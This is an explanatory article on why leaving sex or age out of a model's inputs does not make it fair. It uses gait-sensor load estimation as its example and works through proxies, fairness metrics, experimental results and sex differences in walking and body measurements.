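# Why removing sex or age from a model's inputs does not make it fair: the case of gait and body-measurement data

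## What does it mean to remove a sensitive attribute, and what would count as fair?

Fairness through unawareness is the practice of leaving a personal characteristic, such as sex, age or race, out of a model's inputs and treating the model as fair for that reason. Computer scientists have criticised this practice since at least 2008, mostly with examples from lending, hiring and policing, where the inputs are entries in a table. The problem can also arise in models that use recordings of movement or body measurements, because these data can differ between men and women, or between young and old people, even without labels for sex or age.

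One such model estimates how heavy a load a worker is carrying. Frequent carrying can injure the lower back, and safety specialists need to know the weight to judge the risk, but in many jobs it changes through the shift and is hard to measure. In *Gender and Parity in Statistical Prediction of Anterior Carry Hand-Loads* (2019), Lim and D'Souza tried to infer the load from the way people walk. They attached three inertial sensors (small devices that record acceleration and rotation) to the mid-back, the base of the spine and the right lower leg of 11 men and 11 women. The participants walked a corridor empty-handed, then with boxes of 13.6 and 22.7 kilograms held in front of them. A statistical model used nine numbers describing the movement of the torso and pelvis to assign each walk to one of the three load levels. Sex was not one of those numbers, but the model still made different errors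 for men and women. This matters in practice because more than two dozen commercial systems use machine learning to assess the physical risks workers face, according to *Fairness in Machine Learning-Based Hand Load Estimation* (Rahman, Lim and Chung, 2025).

Whether the missing input makes the load model fair depends on what its absence takes away, and on what fairness requires.

### Attributes, features, labels and proxies

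A sensitive attribute is a personal characteristic, here mostly sex or age, on which a decision should not unfairly depend. A feature is a model input, such as the angle through which the pelvis swings. The label is what the model learns to predict, here the load. Papers on the subject usually use A for the sensitive attribute, X for the features, Y for the label and Ŷ for the model's prediction.

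*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard definition of fairness through unawareness, which an algorithm meets so long as A is "not explicitly used in the decision-making process". Any function of X alone meets it, including the load model, although Lim and D'Souza never offered leaving out A as a safeguard. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term only for deliberate omission and treats data that nobody could collect as a separate problem.

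The weak point of the definition is the word "explicitly", because a model can still use the sensitive attribute through a proxy, which is a feature or combination of features from which someone could infer it. For example, a first name on a résumé can reveal gender by itself. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies* that browsing history reveals it only through a combination of features.

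Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini give an invented example in *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*. A lender's records contain no information on race, but 95% of people from one New York neighbourhood are in the bad-credit class, compared with 25% for the whole city. According to census data, 80% of the neighbourhood's residents are black. Among 100 residents, then, 95 have a bad rating and 80 are black. Even if all 5 residents without a bad rating are black, 75 of the 80 black residents have one. The rate for black residents is therefore at least 94%, more than three and a half times the city's rate, and it can be calculated without a record of any individual's race.

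Proxy capacity is how well the sensitive attribute can be recovered from a set of features, whether or not any model does so. Proxy use means that a model's outputs depend on the information about the attribute in its inputs. High capacity does not imply use, because a model's outputs may not depend on that information. Neither capacity nor use is enough to determine whether the outcome is unfair.

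### Where the idea comes from, and why it appeals

The neighbourhood example grew out of earlier work by the same three researchers. *Discrimination-aware data mining* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2008) studied rules that software extracts from past decisions, such as credit decisions. It showed that deleting all the discriminatory attributes is not enough when someone can combine the rules with background knowledge, such as a census.

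Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, called removing a sensitive attribute "fairness through blindness". Their catalogue of evils included the way around it, redundant encoding, in which a test for group membership is replaced by another that is, in practice, equivalent. For example, deleting a user's sex and the sex he is interested in from his social media profile would almost surely not hide that he is gay, because an informal study had found that the preferences of a man's friends predict his own. Their remedy, the "awareness" of the title, was an explicit and public measure of how similar two people are for the task at hand, and a rule that similar people must receive similar treatment. They conceded that such a measure is hard to construct.

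Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, dismissed unawareness in two sentences, citing the 2008 work, and proposed comparing a model's predictions with the true outcomes in each group. Their criterion, equalized odds, is now a standard one. Unawareness is still debated, and *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness* (Danesi, Frigerio and colleagues, 2026) argues on theoretical grounds that excluding sensitive attributes can reduce fairness.

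Developers keep removing sensitive attributes partly because of what Kusner and colleagues call the rule's "compelling simplicity". A developer can comply by deleting a column and prove it by showing the list of inputs, without collecting anyone's sex or measuring outcomes. The rule also matches a common intuition. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) asked people to write their own fairness criteria for an AI system, and nine participants wrote criteria that kept certain features out of training. One of them wanted to exclude gender, foreign-worker status and telephone.

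Law and privacy are also reasons to leave a sensitive attribute out of a model. *Counterfactual Fair Opportunity* (2023) describes this approach, called unawareness, as the only setting coherent with the law. That reading fits a ban on disparate treatment (deciding by group membership) better than a ban on disparate impact (a neutral rule that burdens one group more). Privacy rules restrict some data too. Grari, Lamprier and Detyniecki (2021), in *Fairness without the sensitive attribute via Causal Variational Autoencoder*, note that a European car insurer cannot ask customers about their origin or religion. But the article they quote from the EU's data protection regulation does not list sex or age, so privacy is a weaker reason to remove those than to remove race. Lim and D'Souza thought that adjusting their model for a worker's build, age and gender might repair it, but saw that an employer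 would then be using protected information to estimate workload.

### How a sensor model gets from acceleration to a prediction

Removing sex from a loan file means deleting a column, but a recording from a worn sensor has no such column. It is a series of measurements of acceleration along three axes and, in most devices, speed of rotation about three axes. Lim and D'Souza's sensors took 125 readings a second.

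Software first smooths the stream to reduce noise and then cuts it into gait cycles. Each cycle runs from one heel strike to the next strike of the same heel, and the software identifies these strikes from the rotation of the lower leg. The next step depends on whether people or the training procedure choose the features.

Lim and D'Souza chose their nine features by hand. Six are the ranges through which the torso and pelvis rotate in each of three planes, and the other three describe how far the torso and pelvis move in or out of step with each other. All nine are gait kinematics, which describe how the body moves in walking but not the forces involved. To cancel individual differences in gait, the researchers expressed every feature as a percentage change from the same person's walk without a load. They classified each gait cycle with a random forest, a set of 500 decision trees that each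 apply a series of tests to the features and then vote. A final calculation combined the cycles of each walk into a single load level.

Rahman and colleagues used a neural network to learn the features. Their data came from 12 sensors with six channels each, and they stretched or compressed every gait cycle to 128 time points, which gives 9,216 numbers per cycle. The network's encoder condenses those numbers into a much shorter list, called the representation or embedding, and another part of the network predicts the load from that list. Nobody decides in advance what the list's entries stand for, so a developer can't tell from reading them whether they track sex. To find out, researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the sensitive attribute from the representation.

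### Measuring fairness

Statistical parity asks whether predictions have the same distribution in each group, or in practice the same average. It takes no account of whether the predictions are right. For a yes-or-no prediction, with A = 0 for women and A = 1 for men, the difference form is

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

Suppose a model flags 30 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men as carrying a heavy load. The difference between the two rates is 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10, where parity would be 0. Grari and colleagues use a ratio, dividing the smaller rate by the larger, which gives 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75, where parity would be 1. That falls short of the "80% rule" that Hardt and colleagues mention from the legal literature.

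For predictions in kilograms, Rahman and colleagues subtract the men's average prediction from the women's. If a model predicts an average of 14 kilograms for women and 16 for men, the result is −2. Every participant in their experiment carried the same set of loads, so a model without errors would have scored zero. In a warehouse where men and women carry different loads on average, even a model without errors would get a nonzero score, so that score would not by itself indicate a fault.

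Equalized odds brings in the truth. It requires that, among people with the same true label, the model predicts "yes" equally often in both groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates (y = 1) and equal false positive rates (y = 0) across groups. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires only equal true positive rates. The invented figures below show how a model can satisfy statistical parity but fail equalized odds.

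| Group | Heavy load, flagged | Light load, flagged | All flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 women | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 50 |
| 100 men | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 50 |

The model flags half of each group, so the parity difference is 0 and the ratio is 1. But it detects 90% of the women's heavy loads and 60% of the men's, and it wrongly flags 10% of the women's light loads and 40% of the men's. An auditor who looked only at parity would pass it. A model can also satisfy equalized odds and fail parity. If 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women carry heavy loads, a model that is always right satisfies equalized odds but has a parity ratio of 0.5. One of Hardt and colleagues' main objections to parity is that it can rule out a perfect prediction.

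When the model predicts a number, the error gap is the difference between groups in how often, how far or in which direction it is wrong. The usual summary is the mean absolute error, the average size of the miss regardless of direction. Direction matters for load, since an underestimate hides strain on the worker's back while an overestimate could, say, keep someone off a job they can do safely. Rahman and colleagues therefore count the two separately. With y for the true load and ŷ for the predicted one:

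Underestimation gap = | average of max(0, y − ŷ) over women − average of max(0, y − ŷ) over men |

Overestimation gap = | average of max(0, ŷ − y) over women − average of max(0, ŷ − y) over men |

Suppose two women and two men each carry 20 kilograms, and the model predicts 22 for both women and 18 for both men. The mean absolute error is 2 kilograms in each group, so there is no gap by that measure. The underestimation gap is 2 kilograms, to the men's disadvantage, and the overestimation gap is 2 kilograms in the opposite direction.

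A model's errors can differ between men and women even when it uses no proxy for sex. As an extreme case, suppose the men in a workplace carry 22.7 kilograms, the women carry 4.5, and a model predicts 13.6 whatever the sensors record. Even if its inputs reveal sex perfectly, the model ignores them. Like any constant prediction, it satisfies both statistical parity and equalized odds, but it underestimates every man's load by 9.1 kilograms and overestimates every woman's by the same amount.

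### Measuring what the inputs reveal

Researchers test whether the inputs contain information about the attribute, which none of these measures shows, by training a classifier to predict sex from the remaining features. Accuracy can mislead because, in a sample that is 90% male, a classifier that always predicts "male" is right 90% of the time. A better measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For example, if a classifier gives three women scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 for being female, and two men 0.6 and 0.2, the woman has the higher score in five of the six possible woman-man pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Ceccon and colleagues use the AUROC to measure the combined strength of the proxies in a dataset.

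The figure means little unless the classifier is tested on new people. Rahman and colleagues had 4,046 gait cycles, but these came from only 22 participants, about 184 cycles each. If a researcher assigned cycles to training and test data at random, nearly every test cycle would have similar cycles from the same person in the training data. A classifier could then learn to recognise 22 individual walks and the sex that goes with each, and it would score very well without learning anything that applies to other people. A subject-wise split prevents this by keeping all of a person's data in either the training set or the test set. Both load studies used one. Lim and D'Souza held out one man and one woman, trained on the other 20 people and repeated this 20 times with randomly chosen pairs, while Rahman and colleagues tested on each participant in turn. Even with this split, their data amount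 to only 22 cases for a claim about men and women in general.

### What the column headed "sex" or "gender" contains

Both load studies sort their participants into two categories. Lim and D'Souza call the variable "gender" and do not report how they assigned it. Rahman and colleagues, who used recordings from Lim's earlier research, call it "biological sex". This inconsistency is typical of the field, where many papers label a column "gender" when it contains only "male" and "female".

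Sex refers to bodily traits such as chromosomes, hormones and anatomy, while gender refers to identity and social role. A person's walk may reflect both sex, through skeletal proportions, and gender, through habit or footwear, and a two-valued label cannot separate them. The label also has no place for intersex or nonbinary people, and a transgender participant's category depends on the wording of the form. A study that reports how accurately sensors reveal sex has measured how well they reproduce this recorded category. Such data cannot show how large the errors are for people who do not fit the categories.

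Wang and colleagues point to *Gender Shades*, a study of facial analysis software. It grouped faces by skin type because racial labels change with time and place. Gait studies might similarly group people by stature or strength. Lim and D'Souza suggested adjusting for both, but neither load study breaks down its errors by stature or strength.

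## Why can a model treat groups differently when it is never told who belongs to which?

A model that never receives a person's sex can still treat men and women differently, for two main reasons. It may infer sex from the other features and shift its predictions accordingly. Or the same reading may mean different things for a woman and a man, so a model that cannot tell them apart is wrong about at least one of them. Developers need to know which is happening, because hiding more information about sex brings the predictions for men and women closer together in the first case but can make the errors worse in the second.

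### Inferring the group from the other features

Models that predict a number usually learn by minimising the average squared error. By that standard, the best prediction is the average outcome among people with the same inputs. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, distinguish two versions of it. A model that receives the sensitive attribute A can predict E[Y | X, A], the average outcome among people who share the features X and belong to the same group. A model without A can at best predict E[Y | X], the average among everyone with those features. A standard identity connects the two:

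E[Y | X] = Σₐ E[Y | X, A = a] × P(A = a | X)

The last term is the probability that someone with features X belongs to group a. The best predictor without sex as an input is therefore an average of the predictions for a woman and for a man with those features, weighted by how likely each sex is given the features. Training moves the model's predictions towards this average because that is where the error is smallest, so nobody has to program the weighting or add a separate part that classifies people by sex.

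The identity also shows that proxy capacity leads to proxy use when women and men with the same features have different average outcomes, because a feature that helps to reveal sex then also helps to reduce the error. If their average outcomes are the same, the two answers are equal and the weights make no difference.

Suppose an employer trains a model on past work scores, which average 40 for women and 60 for men, with equal numbers of each. The only input is whether a person takes short or long steps. This feature matches sex with probability p = 0.8, so 80% of women take short steps and 80% of men take long ones. Within each sex, step length has no connection with the score. The best predictions are then:

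Short steps: 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 60 = 44

Long steps: 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 60 = 56

The model predicts 44 for 80% of women and 56 for the other 20%, so the women's average prediction is 46.4. The men's is 53.6. A gap of 7.2 points remains, although step length is related to the score only through sex.

In general, the two predictions differ by (2p − 1) × 20, and the share of men who receive the higher one is 2p − 1 higher than the share of women who do. The gap between the average predictions for men and women is the product of these two differences, (2p − 1)² × 20.

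| Probability that the feature matches sex | Prediction, short steps | Prediction, long steps | Gap between group averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 48 | 52 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 44 | 56 | 7.2 |
| 0.95 | 41 | 59 | 16.2 |
| 1 | 40 | 60 | 20 |

Because of the square, a weak proxy has little effect by itself, while a strong one restores most of the original difference. The model also treats people according to the sex their features suggest. One man in five takes short steps, so the model gives him 44, as it does most women, although men average 60.

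The gap in predictions does not show whether the model is unfair. At p = 0.8, the model overestimates women by an average of 6.4 points and underestimates men by the same amount. At p = 0.95, these errors shrink to 1.9 points, so a better proxy widens the gap in predictions but reduces the errors. If the scores correctly record something the job requires, the better proxy makes the model more accurate for both groups, but if they record the prejudice of past supervisors, the model reproduces more of that prejudice.

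A cut-off can make the difference between groups larger than in the data. Suppose the employer accepts everyone with a predicted score above 50, and that the true scores in each sex follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20. About 31% of women and 69% of men truly score above 50, a difference of 38 percentage points. But the model accepts everyone with long steps, who make up 20% of women and 80% of men, a difference of 60 points. *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (2022) uses the term "introduced unfairness" for a disparity that is larger in the predictions than in the training labels, and traces it to features that are statistically dependent on the sensitive attribute. Accurate group averages do not prevent it, as Höltgen and Oliver (2025) explain in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, because a group's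 acceptance rate depends on how many of its predictions lie above the cut-off, not on their average.

### How weak proxies add up

Few single measurements match sex as well as step length does in this example, but a model can combine many of them. Suppose a feature follows a normal distribution in each sex, with the same spread, and that the two averages lie 0.8 standard deviations apart. The distributions overlap heavily. The AUROC for such a feature is

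AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where d is the distance between the averages in standard deviations and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. For d = 0.8 this gives about 0.71.

If nine such features vary independently of one another within each sex, their sum separates the sexes better than any one of them does. The distance between the averages grows ninefold, to 7.2, but the standard deviation grows only threefold, to 3, because independent variations partly cancel. The sexes are therefore 7.2 / 3 = 2.4 standard deviations apart, and the AUROC rises to about 0.955. Deleting one of the nine features lowers the AUROC only to about 0.945.

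Correlated features usually add less, because they partly repeat the same information. If every pair of the nine features has a correlation of 0.5 within each sex, the combined separation is only 1.07 standard deviations and the AUROC about 0.78. Even an unlimited number of such features would not raise it above 0.79. This matters for gait, where many measurements describe the same movement. The nine features in Lim and D'Souza's load model, for example, all describe the torso and pelvis, so nobody should assume that they are independent. (Correlation can also help a classifier. If two features rise and fall together but only one of them differs between the sexes, the other can be used to cancel variation that has nothing to do with sex.)

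### When the same reading means different things

Errors can also differ between groups because the model knows too little about sex. Suppose a sensor measures how much a person's sway changes under a load. Loads of 10 and 20 kilograms change women's sway by 10% and 20%, but men's by only 5% and 10%. A developer fits one straight line through zero to all four cases. The slope that minimises the squared error is the sum of load times change, divided by the sum of the squared changes:

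(10×10 + 20×20 + 10×5 + 20×10) / (10² + 20² + 5² + 10²) = 750 / 625 = 1.2

The model therefore estimates the load as 1.2 times the change in sway. The last column of the table shows the best prediction any model could make from sway alone.

| Group | True load (kg) | Change in sway | Estimate from the line (kg) | Best estimate from sway alone (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 10 | 10% | 12 | 15 |
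| Women | 20 | 20% | 24 | 20 |
| Men | 10 | 5% | 6 | 10 |
| Men | 20 | 10% | 12 | 15 |

The line estimates a 20-kilogram load at 24 kilograms for a woman and 12 for a man. On average it overestimates women's loads by 3 kilograms and underestimates men's by 6, so the men would seem to be at less risk than they are. If sex were an input, the developer could eliminate all the errors by using a slope of 1 for women and 2 for men.

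A more flexible model that isn't given sex removes only some of these errors. In this example, only a man can show a change of 5% and only a woman can show a change of 20%, so the model can get both right. But a change of 10% can come from either a woman with 10 kilograms or a man with 20. The best estimate is 15, which is 5 kilograms too high for the woman and 5 too low for the man, and more data of the same kind would not reduce these errors.

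Suppose the model also receives step length, a proxy that matches sex with probability 0.8, as before, and does not depend on the load. For a 10% change in sway, the model can now predict 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 12 kilograms for people with short steps and 18 for people with long ones. The average error in these ambiguous cases falls from 5 kilograms to 3.2. Step length, which separated the two groups' work scores in the earlier example, makes the load estimates more accurate for both groups here.

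Amir Haeri and Zweig, in *The Crucial Role of Sensitive Attributes in Fair Classification*, constructed a similar example about hiring. In their example, university grades distinguish the qualified women from the unqualified, while years of experience distinguish the qualified men. Because most candidates are men, a single straight-line rule mostly fits the men's pattern. It classifies 97% of the men correctly but only 64% of the women. Separate rules for men and women classify everyone correctly.

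### When leaving the attribute out is enough

Unawareness does guarantee some kinds of fairness under the right conditions. Each condition in the table below concerns all the features taken together.

| Condition | Meaning in the load example | What follows without A as an input | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| X is independent of A | Men's and women's movement data have the same distribution | Statistical parity | Errors |
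| X is independent of A, given Y | Men and women with the same load have the same distribution of movement data | Equalized odds | The share flagged, if men and women carry different loads |
| Y is independent of A, given X | Men and women with the same movement data carry the same loads on average, and equally often more or less | The best predictor loses nothing and is right on average in each group | The share flagged and the error rates |

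Checking features one at a time can miss what they reveal in combination. For example, two features might each be high in half of all men and half of all women. If both are high or both are low in every man, while exactly one is high in every woman, then neither feature alone reveals anything about sex, but the pair reveals it completely.

Independence between X and A guarantees statistical parity because a prediction calculated from X cannot carry information about A that X lacks. It does not guarantee equal errors. Suppose again that 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women carry heavy loads, but that the model flags the same share q of each group. If the share flagged differs from the share with heavy loads, at least the difference must consist of errors. The error rate is therefore at least |q − 0.60| for men and |q − 0.30| for women, and whatever the value of q, these add up to at least 0.30.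 Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, give the general rule for any model that satisfies statistical parity:

e₀ + e₁ ≥ | π₀ − π₁ |

Here e₀ and e₁ are the error rates in the two groups, and π₀ and π₁ are the shares of people whose true label is "yes". All of the error can fall on one group. For example, a model that flags 30% of each group could be right about every woman but would miss at least half of the men's heavy loads.

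Parikh and colleagues also tested this on real data, by training models whose representation contained as little information about the sensitive attribute as possible. This goes much further than removing the attribute from the inputs, but it still reduced one disparity while increasing another. On the Adult data, a set of US census records often used to test fairness methods, the parity gap fell from 0.40 to 0.04, but the equalized-odds gap rose from 0.28 to 0.40 and the AUROC for predicting income fell from 0.89 to 0.79. On Dutch census data, the parity gap fell from 0.30 to 0.01, while the equalized-odds gap rose from 0.05 to 0.31.

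Error rates can differ between men and women even if both carry heavy loads equally often. The earlier model flagged half of each group but detected 90% of the women's heavy loads and only 60% of the men's. It could have used a single sensor reading that is high for half of each sex and therefore gives no information about a person's sex.

### Biased labels and missing groups

Both constructed examples produced a gap between men and women, even with equal numbers of each and no wrong labels. Biased labels and underrepresentation are separate problems from proxies, although both interact with them.

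Label bias means that the training labels are systematically wrong for one group. Suppose the supervisors in the work-score example had rated every woman 5 points too low. How well a proxy reveals sex determines how the model distributes this error between women and men. Without any proxy, the model would predict scores 2.5 points too low for everyone. With a perfect proxy, the scores would be 5 points too low for women and unaffected for men. With step length at p = 0.8, they would be 4 points too low for people with short steps and 1 point too low for people with long steps, which averages to 3.4 points for women and 1.6 for men.

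Experiments by Ceccon and colleagues support this account. They falsified training labels and then tested the models on data with the original labels. The Adult data record whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. A logistic regression (a weighted sum of the features, turned into a probability) correctly identified a larger share of high-earning men than of high-earning women, with a gap of 0.08. When the researchers relabelled a fifth of the high-earning women as low earners, the gap rose to 0.21, and when they relabelled all of them, it reached 0.55. In these data, gender could be predicted from the remaining features with an AUROC of 0.93. In two datasets where ethnicity could be predicted with an AUROC of only about 0.7, even relabelling every positive case in the disadvantaged group made no statistically significant difference. In one of them, on employment, the model also began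 to miss more positive cases in the advantaged group, as expected if the mistake spreads to everyone. Comparisons between datasets can mislead because datasets differ in many ways, but Ceccon and colleagues also deleted the strongest proxies from the Adult data one by one and found that the false labels did less damage as the proxies became weaker.

Underrepresentation had less effect. Removing 80% of the women from the Adult training data left the gap at 0.09, and only removing all of them raised it to 0.21. In most of the other datasets, the gap hardly changed even when the disadvantaged group was absent.

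Underrepresentation can matter more when the same reading means different things in each group. With nine women for every man, the slope in the sway example falls from 1.2 to about 1.03, and the model's estimate of a man's 20-kilogram load drops from 12 kilograms to about 10.3. The estimate was already 8 kilograms too low with equal numbers of men and women, so recruiting more men to balance the data would not remove the error.

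### What happened when researchers removed the attribute

The most direct test is to train the same model with and without the attribute and compare the results. Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of bias in Machine Learning*, did this with the Adult data, which cover about 48,000 people. In these data, women have high incomes at 0.36 times the rate of men. Besse and colleagues call this ratio the disparate impact, which is the parity ratio applied to true incomes. They trained a logistic regression, a decision tree and a gradient-boosting model (a sequence of small trees, each of which corrects the errors of those before it). With gender as an input, all three models produced a worse ratio than the one in the data. Removing gender left both the ratio and the accuracy "almost unchanged". Reducing the number of men to match the number of women did not help either. Besse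 and colleagues think the models reconstructed gender from the other variables, which is plausible because one of them, the type of relationship, includes the values "husband" and "wife".

Kamiran and Calders had found much the same with a decision tree. The gap between the shares of men and women predicted to have a high income was 16.48 percentage points with sex as an input and 16.65 without it. But in Dutch census data, where the task was to predict who has a prestigious occupation, removing sex cut the gap by almost half.

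Höltgen and Oliver collected the strongest evidence for removing the attribute. They compared models with and without it on two large sets of newer US census data and on records of Swiss job seekers. Removing it reduced the difference in positive predictions between groups by 15% to 80%, depending on the data, the attribute and the type of model, and accuracy never fell by more than 1%. In a small example, a logistic regression used education and sex to predict whether people in New York earned at least $50,000. Women needed a master's degree to get a positive prediction, while men needed only an associate's degree, a two-year college qualification. Without sex, the model used the same education threshold for everyone and selected more women than men because the women had more education. Accuracy fell only from 70.0% to 69.9%.

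The Swiss experiment imitated an Austrian system that would have denied job training to people with a high predicted risk of long-term unemployment. With gender as an input, a gradient-boosting model put 8.3% of women and 3.9% of men in the high-risk group. Without gender, the shares were 6.1% and 4.5%, and the AUROC fell only from 0.700 to 0.697.

The table compares these results. The gaps are in percentage points, and a positive number means that women received the worse outcome.

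| Data | Model | Gap with sex as an input | Gap without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | Decision tree | 16.48 | 16.65 |
| Dutch occupations | Decision tree | 34.91 | 17.92 |
| New York incomes, from education | Logistic regression | 26.5 | −6.0 |
| Swiss job seekers | Gradient boosting | 4.4 | 1.6 |

Removing a protected attribute can therefore have a large effect, a small one or none. Strong proxies probably explain the Adult result, while in the New York example education was the only remaining feature and did not favour men. The effect also depends on the type of model. A logistic regression that receives sex shifts every woman's score by the same amount, and Höltgen and Oliver show that this shift most affects people near the cut-off. They conclude only that developers should have a good reason for including a protected attribute, not that leaving it out is enough to make a model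 fair.

Removing a sensitive attribute sometimes makes the outcome less fair. Amir Haeri and Zweig trained random forests on the Adult data and found that the models given gender were fairer than those without it by all four criteria they used, including statistical parity and equalized odds. On data from a Portuguese bank, the models given age were slightly less fair than those without it. Before training, they had compared how the other features were distributed in each group. They had expected age to matter less than gender because the groups differed in most features in the Adult data but in fewer in the bank data.

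All of these experiments compare selection rates, or errors in records about income, jobs and finance. Yuan, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Fairness in Classification Parity of Machine Learning Models in Healthcare*, ran a similar test on 46,630 hospital records from intensive care. A random forest predicted at admission how long each patient would stay. With gender as an input, its AUROC was 0.691 for men and 0.672 for women. Without gender, it was 0.689 and 0.677. The gap narrowed but did not close, though they warn that differences of this size may not be statistically significant.

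In another experiment, using 3,772 records, an age-related feature was removed from a model that detects thyroid disease. The AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.990 for patients aged 40 or under, but only from 1.000 to 0.999 for those aged 41 to 70. The differences are again tiny, but this time the gap between the groups grew, because the model lost information that had helped it most with the younger patients.

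## What in a person's walk and build differs with sex and age?

Men are on average taller than women and broader in the shoulders, and the two sexes move their hips, torso and ankles differently when they walk. Older people tend to walk more slowly and take shorter steps. All these groups overlap, so a single measurement can only suggest a person's sex or age. It is a stronger clue when the difference between the group averages is large compared with the spread within each group. Researchers often correct gait data for body size, which removes some but not all of the differences between the sexes.

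### Height and hands

Bruening, Baird and colleagues (2020), in *Whole body kinematic sex differences persist across non-dimensional gait speeds*, measured 24 women and 24 men at an American university. The women's average height was 164.8 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 5.4, and the men's was 180.7, with a standard deviation of 5.8. Suppose that a rule classifies everyone taller than 173 centimetres as a man, and that heights follow a normal distribution in each sex. With Φ(z) again standing for the share of a standard normal distribution below z, the rule is right about these shares:

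Women: Φ((173 − 164.8) / 5.4) = Φ(1.52) = 0.94

Men: Φ((180.7 − 173) / 5.8) = Φ(1.33) = 0.91

A height cutoff of 173 centimetres correctly sorts about 92% of such students by sex. An employer who required applicants to be taller than that would accept 91% of these men and 6% of these women, which is why height rules in hiring have led to discrimination claims.

Healthy students of similar age are an easy case. Phinyomark, Hettinga and colleagues (2014), in *Gender and Age-Related Differences in Bilateral Lower Extremity Mechanics during Treadmill Running*, studied 483 runners aged 18 to 72 at a Canadian clinic. Men were on average 11.7 centimetres taller than women, compared with 15.9 among the students, and heights varied more within each sex. The same cutoff identifies the sex of only about 78% of the runners correctly. The runners are not a random sample of the population either, but there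 are ten times as many of them, and their ages span most of adult life.

A height cutoff chosen in one country can also misclassify people in another. Kwon and Shin (2025), in *What makes females walk at comparable speeds to males?*, measured 151 young adults in South Korea. A cutoff of 168 centimetres would classify 90% of them correctly by sex, but the American students' cutoff of 173 centimetres would classify 37% of the Korean men as women.

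The table applies the same calculation to other body measurements. These come from a US Army survey that the NC State Ergonomics Center's *Anthropometry Summary Tables* (2026) reproduce. The army figures are medians, converted here to centimetres. Each cutoff is about midway between the two groups.

| Measurement | Men (SD), cm | Women (SD), cm | Sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height, American students | 180.7 (5.8) | 164.8 (5.4) | 92% |
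| Height, young Korean adults | 174.7 (5.2) | 161.0 (5.3) | 90% |
| Height, Canadian runners | 178.3 (6.9) | 166.6 (8.3) | 78% |
| Arm span, US Army | 181.2 (8.5) | 165.7 (8.3) | 82% |
| Foot length, US Army | 27.1 (1.3) | 24.4 (1.2) | 86% |
| Hand length, US Army | 19.3 (1.0) | 18.0 (1.0) | 74% |
| Hand breadth, US Army | 8.8 (0.4) | 7.8 (0.4) | 89% |

Hand breadth separates the soldiers by sex better than arm span does, although the average difference is only one centimetre, because hand breadth varies so little within each sex. *Comparing Machine Learning Classifiers and Linear/Logistic Regression* (Miguel-Hurtado, Guest and colleagues, 2016) describes an Indian study that found almost the same figure. A cutoff midway between the male and female averages sorted about 90% of 500 people correctly. The Indian researchers tested the cutoff on the same people they had used to calculate the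 averages, which tends to overstate accuracy, but the army figures suggest that the effect was small.

Miguel-Hurtado and colleagues also photographed the hands of 112 British volunteers and tried to predict sex from 21 measurements of each hand. Their best method was right 88.7% of the time, using only the breadth of the wrist and two lengths on the little-finger side of the right hand. But they tried 24 combinations of hand, classifier and selection procedure, which averaged about 79%, so the best result was probably due in part to chance. A dataset of glove sizes or reach measurements could therefore reveal a good deal about sex, even if it didn't include height.

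### What scaling to body size removes

Tall people take long steps, so a step length in centimetres partly measures height. The usual correction is to divide it by leg length. Speed needs a correction too, because a person with short legs has to work harder to keep up with one whose legs are long. Bruening and colleagues therefore set each person's treadmill to a speed scaled to leg length, known as the Froude speed:

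F = v / √(g × l)

Here v is the speed in metres per second, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 metres per second squared) and l is leg length in metres. The men's legs averaged 0.940 metres and the women's 0.851. At F = 0.48, the middle walking speed, the formula gives 0.48 × √(9.81 × 0.940) = 1.46 metres per second for the average man and 1.39 for the average woman, which matches the 1.5 and 1.4 that the researchers report. (Some publications call v² / (g × l) the Froude speed, which is the square of this quantity.)

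Everyone wore the same model of shoe, walked at three speeds (F = 0.32, 0.48 and 0.64) and then ran at three (0.88, 1.12 and 1.36). Twelve cameras tracked 61 markers on each person's body. For each measurement, the researchers tested whether the sexes differed and whether the difference changed with speed. The last column of the table gives partial eta squared, the share of the variation associated with sex after setting aside the other factors in the analysis.

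| Measurement | Sex difference | Effect of going faster | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step length | Men longer | Difference grew | 0.31 |
| Step length divided by leg length | Not significant | No significant change | 0.05 |
| Side-to-side tilt of the pelvis | Women more | Difference persisted | 0.44 |
| Rotation of the pelvis, seen from above | Women more | Difference grew | 0.32 |
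| Rotation of the torso, seen from above | Women more | Difference grew | 0.57 |
| Bending of the ankle | Women more | Difference grew | 0.22 |
| Side-to-side tilt of the torso | Not significant | No significant change | 0.01 |

Scaling removed the difference in step length, or at least made it too small to detect with 48 people. The movement of the body's centre of mass, scaled in the same way, showed no consistent difference either. Differences in joint angles remained. At the fastest run, the women's torsos rotated through nearly twice the angle of the men's, even though both groups were running at the same scaled speed. An angle is not a length, so it can't be divided by leg length, and the correction can affect it only by changing how fast each person runs.

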